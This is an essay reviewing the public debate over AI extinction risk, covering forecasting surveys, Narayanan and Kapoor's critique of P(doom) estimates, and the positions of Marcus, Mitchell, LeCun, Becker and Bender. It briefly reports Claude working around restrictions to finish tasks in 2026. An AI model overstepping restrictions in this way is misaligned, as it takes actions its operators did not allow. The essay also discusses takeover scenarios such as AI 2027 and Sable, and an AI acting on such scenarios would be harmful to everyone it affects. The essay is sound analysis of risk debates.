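Models can help estimate the extinction risk from asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones happen. Scientists can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power AGI needs, based on guesses about the human brain. Even a perfect estimate would not show whether people would lose control of AGI.

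A good record of predicting elections does not show that a forecaster has any skill at predicting something as different as alien landings. Skill at predicting rare events is also hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it, while the other never reports less than 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Telling them apart with confidence would take about a trillion forecasts using the Brier score, or about a hundred million using the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

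### The tournament and its successors

Narayanan and Kapoor took their figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they considered the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran it from June to October 2022. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 of the 169 forecasters were superforecasters and the rest were experts.

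The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the kind of speculation about superintelligent AI that anyone might offer.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few participants changed their minds after months of argument, although they could earn money by persuading others. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that the estimates partly reflect a person's general outlook. In a smaller study, Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on the question. The worried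 group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. One of the best short-term tests they could think of would be expected to narrow this gap by only about one percentage point.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for May and June 2026. The question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament.

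| Survey | Who answered | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 12% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people | 2.13% |
| 2026 | Experts, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 2% |
| 2026 | Experts, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 10% |

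"Rapid" here means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Even on that assumption, the experts asked in 2026 were slightly less worried than those asked in 2022, although AI had improved enormously in between. The two groups were different people chosen in different ways, so the comparison may show little except how much the answer depends on who is asked.

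The last two rows cannot simply be averaged either. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but it had instead asked them what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. It corrected the wording after readers objected, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

Some of the shorter-term questions from 2022 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counted 38 out of 172, and superforecasters and experts did about equally well on these overall, but experts did better on AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a summary of the institute's work, experts had given the AI advances that happened an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters.

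This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who had advised anyone who trusted extinction estimates at all to prefer those from superforecasters. They can fairly answer that predicting benchmark results and predicting extinction are different skills. Still, people who underestimate how capable AI will become may well underestimate its danger too.

### Two forecasters' replies

Shapira answered within days in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), calling the essay "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". For Bayesians, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, so a person can have one for any event, however unusual. But Narayanan and Kapoor had written that they largely agreed with Alexander's defence of giving probabilities to unique events. They objected to governments acting on estimates of extinction risk.

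Hickman made a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She worked for Metaculus, and previously for the Forecasting Research Institute. She argued that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words such as "negligible" hide how much people disagree. Probabilities also let people see when a forecaster changes his mind. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus forecasters raised their probability of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 70% two weeks before it began, while some commentators were still ruling it out.

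That example is impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that forecasting works for geopolitics. Another of Hickman's examples is more useful, though perhaps not in the way she intended. She imagined someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day. If such an attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand.

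An estimated extinction risk of one in a million is inconsistent with a 1% chance of an event that would leave a one-in-a-thousand risk, because that event alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the estimates had been written as "very unlikely" and "a bit more likely". So a probability can be useful for checking someone's reasoning even when nobody can check its accuracy.

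Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their argument against extinction estimates in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But they had always approved of forecasting milestones whose outcomes people can verify, and Narayanan joined Tetlock and others in writing *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on a new forecasting panel. It found that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, a share that people can measure.

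### One policy at two probabilities

Policymakers often compare options by *expected value*, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor asked readers to imagine one forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. Suppose a policy costs $100 billion and would cut that risk by a tenth. Counting only the eight billion people alive today:

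| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | $12,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 800 | $125 million |

American agencies commonly spend up to about $10 million to save a life. By that standard, the policy is easily worth its cost if the risk of extinction is 1%, but not if it is one in a million. It breaks even at about one in 80,000. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about track records, no record of past forecasts, however long, could show which forecaster to believe.

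A government shouldn't necessarily use the lower number. Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil, pointed out that uncertainty can be a reason to act as well as a reason not to. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that the second forecaster is right and a 10% chance that the first is. Weighted by those chances, their estimates average about 0.1%, and at that risk the policy costs $125,000 per life saved. That is still a bargain, even though the official thinks the second forecaster is probably right.

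This also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints about bias. They noted that the usual scoring rules lead a forecaster with a wide range of estimates to report the mean, though the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a belief. For the official, the median is one in a million and the mean, which an expected-value calculation requires, is a thousand times higher.

Their stronger objection is to the assumption that the policy would cut the risk by a tenth. They argue that nobody knows how much a restriction on AI would help, or even whether it would help or harm. If the policy raised the risk by a tenth, a high estimate of extinction risk would be a strong argument against it. Another reader of the 2024 essay noticed a related problem. A person's P(doom) usually already allows for what others will do to prevent the catastrophe, so a low estimate doesn't show that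 prevention is unnecessary.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compared some of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. If extinction is bad enough because it prevents every future life, almost any probability of it would justify almost any policy. The official's calculation doesn't depend on future lives, since it counts only people alive now.

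Their case depends less on arithmetic than on who bears the burden of proof. They left out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their own numbers. That is a reasonable principle for a liberal government, but someone who expects a catastrophe will ask why it should protect AI companies and not the people those companies might endanger.

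### Asteroids and nuclear war

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished *speculative* risks, meaning those where the true risk might be zero and further research could show this. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it was on course to hit. A 10% estimate for nuclear war over the next decade, by contrast, would mostly reflect uncertainty about what people will do, which more observations won't remove. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as speculative, like the asteroid risk, because it depends on assumptions about AI systems that research could test.

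Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, doubted that the distinction was sharp. Nuclear forecasters have no agreed method either. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Samotsvety (2024), another such group, reported individual estimates of the chance of a third world war ranging from 10% to 40%. Alexander also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor take some other risks seriously, such as AI eroding social trust, without a precise model of them.

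He conceded that AI was the harder case, but thought it differed only in degree. The difference is large. On Metaculus, the upper quartile of forecasts for nuclear war was 2.5 times the lower quartile, while in the 2022 tournament, the upper quartile of AI experts' estimates of AI risk was 48 times the lower quartile.

Calling a risk speculative also has less effect on policy than either side's tone suggests. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk, and astronomers responded by observing it with telescopes. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to pay for research and collect evidence on AI risks. That research might show whether trained networks develop aims of their own, but not whether a president who fears China would put them in charge of an army.

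### March 2020

Alexander's second objection was that waiting for certainty can be disastrous. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about COVID-19. "Growthers" saw how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan and extrapolated to a pandemic. "Base-raters" pointed out that the world usually doesn't change very quickly, and doubted the worst scenarios even when they couldn't say exactly why. Alexander thought Narayanan and Kapoor were reasoning like the base-raters. He said people should have acted on their best guess instead of assuming that a sufficiently uncertain danger was safe to ignore.

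He anticipated the complaint that he had picked a convenient case and ignored false alarms, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. He replied that he was only asking people to use the best tools they had.

A more serious problem for the analogy is that epidemiologists had records of past pandemics and a well-tested theory of how infections spread, so an estimate for COVID-19 had a sound basis by Narayanan and Kapoor's own test. Alexander answered that people at the time still dismissed it as based on assumptions. He is right, but the fact that officials can ignore good evidence is not a reason to trust an estimate that has no evidence behind it.

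The analogy works better as a warning about delay. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in 2024 that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, and they didn't want governments to do nothing.

### Policies for several futures

Instead of choosing a probability, they want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their 2025 essay sorts ways to build resilience into four groups:

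- **Protecting society in general**, including the free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond**, through research, transparency rules for AI developers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
- **Preparing for harm from AI**, with early-warning systems, incident reports, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- **Spreading AI and control over it more widely**, by encouraging competition, open models and several regulators.

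They think the first three would help whatever happens. They admit that the last might make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

They reject *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open models. They argue that knowledge of how to build such AI is already widespread, and that falling costs would force governments to adopt ever harsher controls. They also argue that a market with only a few models would leave everyone exposed to the same flaws.

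In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also prefers resilience as a defence against misuse. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, that countries that cope well with accidents and misuse will gain more from AI over time.

Resilience is especially useful against smaller disasters, which forecasters think are far more likely. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

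Alexander agreed with much of the list, including transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reports and cooperation between countries. He disputed the idea that spreading AI widely makes it easier for governments to respond to surprises. He asked whether a government that had to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. He also denied that his team wanted to ban open models while leaving the companies alone, since he expected the companies to reach dangerous capabilities first.

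### Distant risks

Narayanan and Kapoor saw no need to plan beyond the world they describe, in which AI is advanced but controllable. They wrote that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for industry but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

Alexander took this to mean that they might expect the next stage in 50 to 100 years, though he stressed that he was guessing. He argued that even a danger that far away would justify some preparation now. People today wish earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less and been more careful with antibiotics.

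His examples assume that the earlier generations knew what to do. A doctor in the 1950s could have prescribed fewer antibiotics, but a mill owner in 1780 probably couldn't have done anything useful about computer viruses. AI is more like the antibiotics case, because people can already study misaligned models and practise restraining them. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI risks, so they and Alexander mostly disagree here about how much to spend and on which risks.

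### If AI 2027 is right about speed

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. If putting these in place took 18 months, developers would meanwhile make more than 37 years' worth of ordinary progress in AI research at Kokotajlo's 25-fold speed-up, or about two and a half years' worth at the 1.7-fold speed-up his team estimated for Anthropic.

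Measures already in place would still help. A laboratory that checks orders for synthetic DNA makes an attack harder, whether a person or an AI system places the order. Whistleblower protections and transparency rules might matter even more, because in *AI 2027* the decisive events happen inside a company before the public sees a product. But defences that people improve after each failure would fall behind, and people could not recover from extinction.

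Similarly, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters in the 2026 survey agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The median expert's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress.

The case against restrictions also depends on how fast AI advances. Kapoor and Narayanan granted in May that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, but argued that it could gain only a few months, because open models are just months behind the best closed ones. If *AI 2027* is right about how soon superintelligence follows automated research, a few months could double the time available to prepare.

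Their plan to change course if AI turns out differently than they expect would also fail for open models. A government can repeal a rule or add another regulator, but nobody can take back an open model once a company has released it and people have copied it. If superintelligence might be a year or two away, that is a good reason to hold back the most capable open models while pursuing the rest of their list.

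## Marcus, Mitchell and Becker on how plausible catastrophe is

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly object to what governments might do with estimates of extinction risk. Marcus, Mitchell and Becker argue about the catastrophe itself, and people often treat them as if they shared one opinion. But a writer who rejects AI doom could mean any of these:

- AI could never cause human extinction.
- AI might cause it one day, but is very unlikely to do so soon.
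- Nobody has shown how AI would cause it.

Different evidence bears on each view. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against the view that dangerous AI is many decades away, but they don't show how everyone would die. Marcus holds the second and third views. Mitchell came close to the first, at least in 2023.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The Munk Debates, which the Canadian Aurea Foundation runs, poll the audience before and after, and the side that gains support wins. Each speaker had a six-minute opening and a short rebuttal, and the four then argued freely for about 40 minutes before their closing statements.

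*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) summarizes Mitchell's arguments. Von Wendt sides with Bengio and Tegmark and describes himself as heavily biased, so his summary may be a little unkind to her. According to him, she argued that AI will remain below the human level for a long time, has no will of its own, and would not make existing threats much worse in the hands of malicious people. She called the fear of extinction ungrounded speculation, said people have always been afraid of technology, and worried that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI is already doing.

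Mitchell also argued that a superintelligent AI would be smart enough to understand what people really wanted from it. This is her weakest argument because, as a reader of von Wendt's post pointed out, the AI might understand what people wanted and not care.

Her argument about attention is better, but talk of extinction could be a harmful distraction even if the risk is real. So the argument can't show whether AI poses an existential threat, which was the motion.

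LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with Mitchell, his debate partner, about a good deal. He thought superintelligence was possible but that some important elements were still missing. He expected developers to make it docile and to refuse to build anything unsafe, and he expected good people to have better AI than bad people. He considered extinction from AI about as likely as extinction from an asteroid, a risk Tegmark put at one in 100 million.

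Mitchell therefore relied on AI staying weak, while LeCun relied on AI becoming strong enough to police other AI. This disagreement didn't hurt their side in the debate, because the motion would fail if either of them was right. Von Wendt suspected that it even helped, because LeCun looked moderate next to Mitchell. But a listener who found both persuasive had no consistent reason to feel safe.

### How the speakers talked past each other

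The motion gave no date and didn't mention any particular kind of AI. Mitchell's doubts about present systems addressed the view that superintelligence is coming soon, but the motion could be true even if superintelligence were 80 years away and worked quite differently from today's systems. Bengio also told the audience that superhuman AI might be five to 20 years off, which made it easy to think the motion depended on this forecast.

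LeCun's confidence also caused confusion. He thought extinction wouldn't happen because people would prevent it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to take the threat seriously so that they would prevent it. People who hold these two views may differ only in whether they call AI dangerous. Their real disagreement was about how hard prevention is, since LeCun thinks it is easy to give an AI system a docile character, and Bengio and Tegmark don't.

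Von Wendt first reported that Bengio had put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in a reply underneath, saying that this was the probability of superhuman AI and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. Von Wendt first reported 61% to 39%, but the organisers' published tally was 64% to 36%, which made Mitchell and LeCun the winners under the debate's rules.

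The result is very weak evidence about their arguments. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the email. Even if the audience hadn't changed its mind, two random samples of 1,000 people from it would differ by at least three points about one time in six. Nearly two thirds of those who voted still thought AI was an existential threat after hearing Mitchell and LeCun.

According to another of von Wendt's readers, LeCun said that evening that large language models would soon become obsolete. The prediction has not held up, since models developed from them were proving famous theorems in 2026.

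### Marcus and Shapira

Marcus gave interviews on the same subject that month. In The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), he said that AI's threat to human existence might currently be "overblown". A longer version of the interview, Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, shows that he was still worried. He described a scenario in which people use AI to cause chaos in the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the two countries end up in a nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he said.

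Marcus has long distinguished the probability of extinction from the probability of catastrophe. In a post later in 2023, he complained that many people in AI scoff at discussing the odds of extinction and that few want to discuss the odds of catastrophe either.

Marcus defended this distinction against Shapira in May 2025. The Doom Debates episode page lists Shapira's P(doom) as about 50% and Marcus's as less than 1%. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus wrote that he had told Shapira catastrophe was likely but extinction was "vanishingly unlikely". He reasoned that people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread over the whole planet. He also thought AI was unlikely to be malicious any time soon. He mainly feared that bad people would use it, for example to make biological weapons at home, but thought others could eventually stop most such attacks.

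Marcus has a point about the word "extinction", because a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave 800,000 alive, which is enough to start again. But most people who give a P(doom) would count such a disaster as doom, so part of the gap between his number and Shapira's comes from what they count. This can't explain the whole gap, because Marcus thought people would contain a catastrophe, and Shapira doesn't think they could contain a superintelligence.

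In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, Shapira (2026) later defended three claims against a series of challengers at a conference in Berkeley. He argued that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will have aligned the first such systems, and that even if they are aligned, the situation they create will be lethal in the end, apparently because competition will leave people with too few resources.

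Marcus's argument from geography holds for a disease or a war, which burns out or ends, but it is much weaker for an opponent that keeps looking for survivors and gets better at finding them. Even an AI without malice would kill people on remote islands, without looking for them, if it covered the planet in power stations and data centres. Nick Bostrom makes this point with his example of an AI that turns everything into paper clips. Marcus knows the argument but finds the example contrived.

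That left Marcus and Shapira disagreeing about whether such an AI is coming and whether it would want anything. Human resilience is little comfort if Shapira is right about both, but Shapira's 50% is far too high if Marcus is right about either.

### Three per cent

In July 2025 Marcus raised his estimate of the chance of extinction to about 3% because he had become more frightened of Elon Musk, rather than more impressed by AI.

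Marcus's list of what it might take to ruin the planet included a very powerful person with devoted followers, influence over governments and what people read, an appetite for military contracts and risk, and indifference to the consequences. That person would also have to put AI he couldn't properly control in charge of a great deal, though the AI wouldn't have to be very smart.

Several things that month convinced Marcus that Musk fitted the list. When Musk introduced Grok 4 on 9 July, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. Grok kept producing antisemitic and violent text, and the company seemed to be correcting it by trial and error. Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots, and the American defence department had begun to use Grok.

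Marcus thought 3% was still lower than most people in the industry would say. He gave Musk almost no chance of having a billion robots by the end of the decade, and he thought Grok was hardly smart enough to plan world domination.

His reasoning doesn't need superintelligence, the assumption that sceptics attack most often. His estimate also depends heavily on regulation and on the character of whoever runs the companies. But his account ends with an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", and he doesn't explain how that harm would kill everyone, which he had told Shapira two months earlier was the hard part. A careless billionaire makes catastrophe more likely, but it is less clear why he would triple the chance of extinction.

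### Marcus on *AI 2027*

Marcus had already criticized *AI 2027* at length soon after it came out. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called it an effective thriller that people should not mistake for science, and he made two main objections.

He argued that the scenario requires a series of unlikely events. As an illustration, he supposed that it depends on eight independent events, each with a 5% chance of happening on time, a figure he called generous. The chance that all eight happen is then 0.05^8, or about four in 100 billion, and he concluded that he was much more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

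The answer depends almost entirely on the 5%:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight, if independent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 43% |

Marcus's figure also depends on the eight steps being independent, which he assumed only for simplicity. If the steps always happened together or not at all, a 5% chance of each would mean a 5% chance of the whole scenario, more than a billion times his figure. The steps are linked, as they were in Narayanan's version of this argument, so the true probability is somewhere between the two.

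A low probability for the exact scenario would be little evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. Lifland and his colleagues accept that each detail they added made the story less likely. A war can be likely even if the chance of it following one particular script is tiny. Marcus partly recognised this when he complained that the team had described no other scenarios and given no probabilities for them.

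His other objection was that *AI 2027* doesn't explain how anyone would build its five AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each far better than the last. Agent-2, for example, improves because data centres full of its copies produce artificial training data day and night. Marcus granted that this works for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. He didn't see how it could work for a question such as what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a drone war, because nobody knows the right answer to train on.

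This was a good prediction. The largest gains since then have been in mathematics and code, and METR still finds models weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. His predictions about speed were worse. He thought *AI 2027* almost certainly underestimated the time left to prepare "by years if not decades", and expected research agents to remain unreliable demonstrations for years. He may have been right that AI wouldn't be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. But a year later METR credited AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic, and the *AI 2027* team calculated that the company was ahead of the scenario.

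Marcus also doubted that following instructions would give a language model drives of its own, as it does in *AI 2027*. He wrote that no model had yet developed such drives "in any deep sense". Claude's habit in 2026 of working around restrictions to finish a task looks a bit like the drives in the scenario, which come from training a model to complete its tasks. The effect on the website's owner may be much the same whether or not the habit reflects a deep drive.

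Marcus granted the team more than his tone suggests. He liked their aim of making people act, and thought their appendix on automated coding made a decent argument that it *could* arrive in 2027. He said he could not promise that AGI wouldn't arrive within ten years, and that the world wasn't prepared for it. But he feared that the scenario would speed up the race it warned against, by frightening hawks in Washington and Beijing and by advertising the AI companies to investors. Kokotajlo has admitted that he shares the first worry. Marcus would prefer an international research effort on safer kinds of AI, modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

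### With Kokotajlo and Hendrycks

Marcus raised some of these points with Kokotajlo in person when they appeared with Hendrycks on Machine Learning Street Talk in June 2025. Kokotajlo defended his median forecast of 2028 by citing growth in computing power and progress on coding. Marcus answered that AI still had the gaps he had described in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*.

They were much closer on what to do. A summary of the Machine Learning Street Talk episode lists three red lines that the panel discussed. Nobody should let AI improve itself without human involvement, nobody should release agents with expert hacking skills without strong safeguards, and developers should protect the files that contain their most capable models from theft. Marcus asked why everyone assumed that stopping AI was impossible. He had grown more pessimistic about politics, and doubted that such acquisitive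 companies would share the wealth they promised. Kokotajlo thought stopping was reasonable if the present course was leading to a terrible outcome, but preferred to develop AI slowly and study it along the way. Hendrycks was sceptical about stopping now and wanted countries to first agree to ban fully automated self-improvement.

The man who thought AGI was furthest away was at least as willing to consider stopping as the two who thought it was close. This is understandable, because someone who thinks present methods are a dead end gives up less by stopping work on them.

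### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares make a bolder claim than Kokotajlo and attach no date to it. Marcus reviewed their book for the Times Literary Supplement in September 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he told his own readers neither to panic nor to dismiss the book. Tegmark had called it the most important book of the decade and the New York Times had compared it to Scientology; Marcus placed the truth somewhere in between. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that he found the book deeply flawed, but with much that is instructive and worth heeding.

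A year later, Marcus (2026) revisited his objections in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He called the book the best attempt he had seen to explain how AI would exterminate people, but still found the explanation weak and unconvincing. He asked how superintelligent machines that wanted to take over, and that nobody could unplug, would go on to kill every last person. He thinks writers like Yudkowsky underrate people and know nothing about how wars work.

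Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this in their book. They tell a story in which an AI called Sable causes human extinction, but offer it as only one of many possible illustrations. They argue that it is often easier to predict an outcome than the route to it. For example, we can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. Their story also makes fewer assumptions than critics tend to think. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Sable considers making itself much smarter but decides that it can't yet, because it doesn't know how to make the smarter version share its aims.

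The chess comparison explains why being unable to say how a much cleverer opponent would win is little reassurance. But it assumes that the opponent is trying to win and that cleverness decides the game, and sceptics doubt both. A chess program also has to trap only one king, whereas an AI would have to defeat a great many people.

Marcus's demand is hard to meet. He multiplied together the probabilities of the details in *AI 2027* and got almost zero, but he objects to general arguments because they don't explain how catastrophe would happen. Safety researchers could reasonably ask what argument would satisfy him. He has suggested a decision tree that covers many routes to catastrophe and gives each a probability, which neither the scenario nor the book provides.

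Becker also reviewed the book that September, for The Atlantic, and was harsher. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to make a scientific case based on evidence. He agrees with them less than Marcus does, because Marcus expects superintelligence eventually and Becker finds the idea implausible.

Becker's complaint is partly fair, since nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence. But some steps of the argument can be tested on smaller systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think that current training methods give AI aims nobody chose. Anthropic's reports of what Claude did on real websites are evidence about that, but only weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do. No experiment yet supports the step from unwanted aims to universal death, and Becker and Marcus make the same objection to it.

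### The argument in autumn 2026

Marcus wrote in September 2026 because the risk of human extinction from AI had become television news. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for a combined three years or so, told CNN's Anderson Cooper that people might not be here in five years. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took this for a blunder or marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares, although well-known figures in AI had been making similar estimates for years.

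Marcus did not think it was marketing. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted his evidence that people inside the companies really are afraid. He found it terrifying that they kept building the technology anyway. But he didn't think working on AI made them experts on how the world works outside AI.

In his headline, Marcus denied that AI would kill everyone by 2030. He wrote that machines are not trying to take over "at present nor anytime soon" and that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. Hubinger was talking about the next ten years rather than the next few, so both could be right. Marcus did not give a new percentage to replace his 3%, and nothing in the post suggests that the year's results had changed his mind about extinction.

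He had become angrier about the effect of talking about catastrophe. He argued that every time doomers scream that AI will kill everyone, investors give the companies billions more, and that a decade of this has produced no working solution to alignment. He thought that helping OpenAI and Anthropic in this way might be one of the worst things humanity has ever done. He offered no evidence that fear brought in the money, and investors may also have been responding to the companies' rapidly growing revenue.

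LeCun still thinks the risk is small. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he called any estimate a wild guess but said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a much weaker claim than his earlier comparison with an asteroid. Forecasters think nuclear war is far more likely than a deadly asteroid, so the risk of doom could be a lot lower than the risk of nuclear war and still be thousands of times higher than one in 100 million.

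In October, Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus expected AI to cause deaths. Marcus told Fox Business that the White House was wrong to let AI companies police themselves, and that doing so left infrastructure vulnerable.

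## Bender and Hanna's rejection of the question, and the replies

Bender and Hanna would rather not argue about extinction, unlike Marcus, who will argue about it with almost anyone. They deal with AI safety mostly on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, where they read a document aloud or play a video and make fun of it. People who take the risk seriously have answered in reviews and essays. No debate between Bender or Hanna and a safety researcher seems to be on record.

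Bender and Hanna's refusal to debate is deliberate. Bender and Hanna (2025) spent most of the episode *AGI* on *AI 2027*, whose team had encouraged readers to state their disagreements publicly so that everyone could see years later who was right. Hanna replied "I don't wanna debate you, bro", because she thought every assumption in the scenario was absurd. Bender said they would ridicule it instead, and that serious AI researchers ought to shun the *AI 2027* team.

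### Bender against Bubeck

On 25 March 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who builds language models and had led a well-known 2023 paper claiming to see "sparks" of AGI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), they argued about whether language models really understand or only mimic their training data, not about catastrophe.

Bender said that people in conversation use context and cues from the speaker as well as the words. A language model learns only from the form of the words, so the reader supplies the meaning in a chatbot's replies. She said the claim that such a system understands is extraordinary, and that nobody could verify it while companies hide their training data. A good answer may show only how closely the model fits that data.

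Bubeck didn't really defend the claim in the sense she meant. He thought benchmarks measure progress but not understanding, which he called "in the eye of the beholder", and he suggested people ask whether a chatbot has helped *them* understand more. He also said language models might make breakthroughs in mathematics, but that people wouldn't accept a breakthrough until they fully grasped it.

He was right about the breakthroughs. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the first historically significant one as a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which an unreleased OpenAI model found and OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026. He was only half right about acceptance. The Lean community confirmed the Riemann proof although hardly anyone can follow it, but De Toffoli and Duede refuse to call it a proof, for much the reason Bubeck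 gave. They concede that mathematicians' own proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, so they aren't asking for more rigour.

### The octopus

Bender's argument about form predates ChatGPT. In 2020 she and the computational linguist Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and able to talk only through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it notices which signals tend to follow which, until it can predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

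Small talk goes well, because the octopus has heard a lot of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are and couldn't build the catapult, but it can get by with a compliment. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. The octopus has heard no message like this one and can't connect the words to actual bears and sticks, so it can't work out what A should do.

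Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, which they defined as the link between words and what a speaker wants to communicate.

Chatbots now give reasonable advice about bears. This doesn't refute the story, because they were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. But people have written down so much of what they know about the world that the story is a poor guide to what a model will fail at. Developers also train models on images and reward them for right answers, and the octopus had neither kind of training. In *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book, a philosophy blogger complains that they look only at text prediction and ignore this later training.

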